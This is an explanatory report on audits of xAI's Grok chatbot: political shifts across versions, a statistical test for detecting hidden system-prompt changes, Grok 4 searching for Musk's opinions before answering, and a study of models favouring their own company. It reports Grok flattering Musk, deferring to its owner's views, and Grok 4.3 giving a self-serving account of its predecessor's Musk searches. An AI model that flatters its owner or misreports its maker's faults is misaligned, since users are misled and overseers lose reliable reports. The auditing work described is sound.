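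By 2026, the app's system prompt no longer explained all of Grok's conservative answers. The Washington Post and the Swedish researchers queried Grok 4.3 through APIs and still got conservative answers on gender. In the Post's test, Grok gave only the right-wing position on trans rights. These answers must come from training or from instructions that xAI adds to API requests.

Changing the model can also shift Grok's politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. The simulated users first revealed their views, then asked three times whether abortion should be legal. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

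When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still gave strong conservatives very restrictive answers, averaging 0.83, but its answers to strong liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. If refusals count as 5, the overall average is 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so a simple bias score would not have shown most of the change.

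Timoneda notes that the change fits Musk's public statements but that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it. Abortion is also a weak test of whether Grok follows Musk's views, because he has said much less about it than about birth rates, immigration or gender. A stronger test would compare the two versions on those three subjects and on others he has never discussed.

### Detecting a new prompt from the answers alone

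The Times could run its test only because it had the old prompts. Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical method that needs only the chatbot's answers. An auditor asks a fixed set of open questions several times each, saves the answers, and does the same again later. Software turns every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor averages the embeddings from each period and calculates how similar the two averages, *a* and *b*, are:

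*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

This "cosine similarity" is 1 if the averages point in the same direction and lower if they don't. It will rarely be exactly 1, because a chatbot words its answers differently each time. To see how much difference chance produces, the auditor mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates *s*, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a similarity no higher than the real one. If it is below 5%, the auditor reports a change.

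Kröger and Barkett first tried the test on two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model, using short prompts slanted towards a religion or a conspiracy theory. It was correct for 95% to 100% of the prompt pairs. For Grok 4, they compared xAI's published system prompt with a version they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The test was correct in all 50 comparisons, 37 with different prompts and 13 with identical ones.

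This result shows that the method can detect a slanted edit to a long, real prompt. It doesn't show that xAI steered Grok, because the researchers made the edit themselves. All 37 comparisons also used the same heavy edit, which referred to biblical values and limited government. The researchers couldn't try the prompt behind the South Africa replies because xAI never made it public.

The method also reacts to harmless changes. Earlier work found that even typing errors in a system prompt can set it off. With a 5% threshold, an auditor who tested an unchanged chatbot every week would get two or three false alarms a year. The test doesn't show which way the answers moved, or whether they were neutral to begin with. The published Grok 4 prompt served as the neutral baseline, though it included the instruction to assume that the media are biased. The method would be most useful as a cheap way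 for auditors to decide when to repeat a test like the Times'.

### Looking up Musk's opinions

Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions*, Grok displayed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views", referred to 29 of his posts and 35 web pages, and answered "Israel". In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) reported the same behaviour on the first attempt with a new account.

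Howard wrote that less sensitive topics didn't trigger the search. But AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reported that Grok also consulted Musk's position when asked whether humans should colonize Mars. That question isn't especially sensitive, though Musk is famous for his answer to it. Both questions ask for an opinion, which fits xAI's explanation. The company said that when a user asked what Grok thought, the model inferred that it should match the views of xAI or Musk and searched for them.

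xAI agreed that this was wrong for a truth-seeking AI, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). It added a line to the system prompt saying that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of system prompts, dates this addition to 15 July.

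These reports show that the searches happened, but not how much they affected the answers. Grok might have said "Israel" without them. A tester could check this by asking the same opinion questions many times, with Musk's posts included in the search results and with them removed. The new instruction may also have stopped the visible searches without removing Grok's tendency to follow Musk's views, since a model can learn his opinions in training and wouldn't need to look them up.

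### Questions about Musk and xAI

PolitiFact reported that in February 2025, X users discovered that someone had altered Grok so that it wouldn't name Musk as a spreader of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking for confirmation. About three months later, xAI gave a similar explanation for the South Africa replies.

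In November 2025, days after the release of Grok 4.1, Grok began ranking Musk above almost anyone users mentioned. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* reported that Grok called him a better role model than Jesus and said a team should have drafted him before quarterback Peyton Manning in 1998. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* describes a physical comparison between Musk and the actor Willem Dafoe. Grok said it had no public data for the comparison but still chose Musk, citing his contributions to humanity.

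Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts. Some users were certainly trying to get absurd answers, but a plain question about who is better is hardly adversarial. 404 Media wrote that somebody had seemingly reprogrammed Grok to praise its owner, but the reported answers don't prove that either. Asking the same questions about another billionaire would have shown whether Grok was flattering Musk in particular or anyone a user asked about.

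Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, made a similar comparison on a large scale, with companies instead of people. They gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 of those companies' models. The models answered 25 kinds of question about the stories, such as whether an article was accurate or how it reflected on the chief executive. LLM judges rated how favourable each answer was to the company, from 1 to 5.

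The partiality score measures how much more favourable a company's models are about its own controversies than about other companies', after adjusting for how favourable each model is in general and how bad each story is. A score of 1 would mean the models were as favourable as possible about their own company and as unfavourable as possible about every other.

| Company | Partiality towards itself | 95% interval |
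|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

xAI's models were about four times as partial as OpenAI's. Their score is equivalent to about 0.6 points on the judges' five-point scale, which is enough to matter but would be hard to notice in a single conversation. Grok 4.20 scored 0.183 and the newer Grok 4.3 scored 0.130, so the bias may be shrinking. The newest models were also the least partial at the other three companies with a clear bias. Finke and Casper warn that newer models may be better at recognising tests.

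One of Grok 4.3's most biased answers was about its predecessor's searches for Musk's opinions. When asked whether the user should treat xAI differently because of these searches, it answered "No changes needed" and called the behaviour a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had detected and fixed. It credited xAI with finding a problem that users had already made public.

Finke and Casper can't say why the bias exists. A company might deliberately train its model to protect the company's reputation, or do so by accident, for instance by training it on employees' writing. The tendency might also have developed without anyone at the company directly causing it. Grok's political lean could also explain part of its score. Many of xAI's controversies involve race, gender or Musk's politics, and a model that leans conservative might treat such stories as less serious whichever company they concerned.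 Testing Grok on similar scandals at another company popular with conservatives would help separate the effect of its politics from any bias toward xAI.

### When Grok contradicts Musk

Grok has also criticised its owner. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reports that when users asked Grok that question in January 2025, it said no, citing misinformation and labour practices at Musk's companies. In June, Musk wrote "Shame on you, Grok" and called its sourcing "terrible" after it cited Media Matters, a liberal group that he has sued.

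In February 2026 Musk praised Grok 4.20 for denying that America is on stolen land. But when asked separately, Grok said that many historians and legal scholars describe the way the United States acquired much of its land as theft, coercion or treaty violation, according to Dagens' *Elon Musk boasts Grok denies US was built on stolen land*.

Some larger tests also found no favouritism. Grokipedia's biographies gave no clear advantage to Republicans whose races Musk's political action committee had funded. Promptfoo concluded that Grok 4 was harsher on Musk's companies than its rivals were, though Promptfoo's scale measured political lean instead of criticism.

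All this makes it very unlikely that Grok simply repeats Musk's opinions. He may still influence its answers, because he has demanded changes when Grok contradicted him. Grok's answers on political violence and threats to civilization moved towards his views after he complained. Journalists were more likely to write about these two cases because the answers changed, so the cases don't show how often his complaints succeed.

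A researcher could collect all of Musk's public complaints about Grok's answers and match each one with a question on a similar subject that he hadn't mentioned. If his complaints had no effect, the answers he complained about and the answers to the matched questions would move towards his views about equally often.

The same caution applies to case reports in general. They can establish that someone intervened and that Grok's answers changed, especially when the company admits it, but not how common the problem is, because people share Grok's strangest replies and ignore the rest. For example, the antisemitic trope appeared more than 100 times in an hour. If @grok was then posting about 26,000 replies an hour, the rate Mei and colleagues found in late August, those 100 would have been roughly 0.4% of the total. A test with a few hundred questions could miss a failure that rare, even a very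 serious one.

### What publishing the prompts achieves

After the South Africa replies, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to let the public comment on every change. It also promised stricter internal review and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI deserves credit for publishing its prompts when many rivals don't. Because the prompts were public, journalists found the new instruction about media bias within days, and Kröger and Barkett could use the Grok 4 prompt in their experiment. *Who Controls the Conversation?* could also trace several changes made to the prompt within one week of July 2025.

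xAI's published record of Grok's system prompts has gaps. xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic replies quoted a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this line wasn't in the published history. Willison also criticised xAI for updating the public copy by hand and recommended automatic updates. Without them, readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

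Even a complete record of the app's prompts would leave out other ways of influencing Grok. Convovo's researchers found about 1,240 tokens in each API request that they could neither read nor remove. Training can also change the opinions a model expresses while its prompt stays the same. To detect such changes, outsiders need to ask each new version the same questions and save the answers, because xAI can withdraw old versions. Timoneda could compare Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 only because the Grok 3 conversations had been saved before that model became unavailable.
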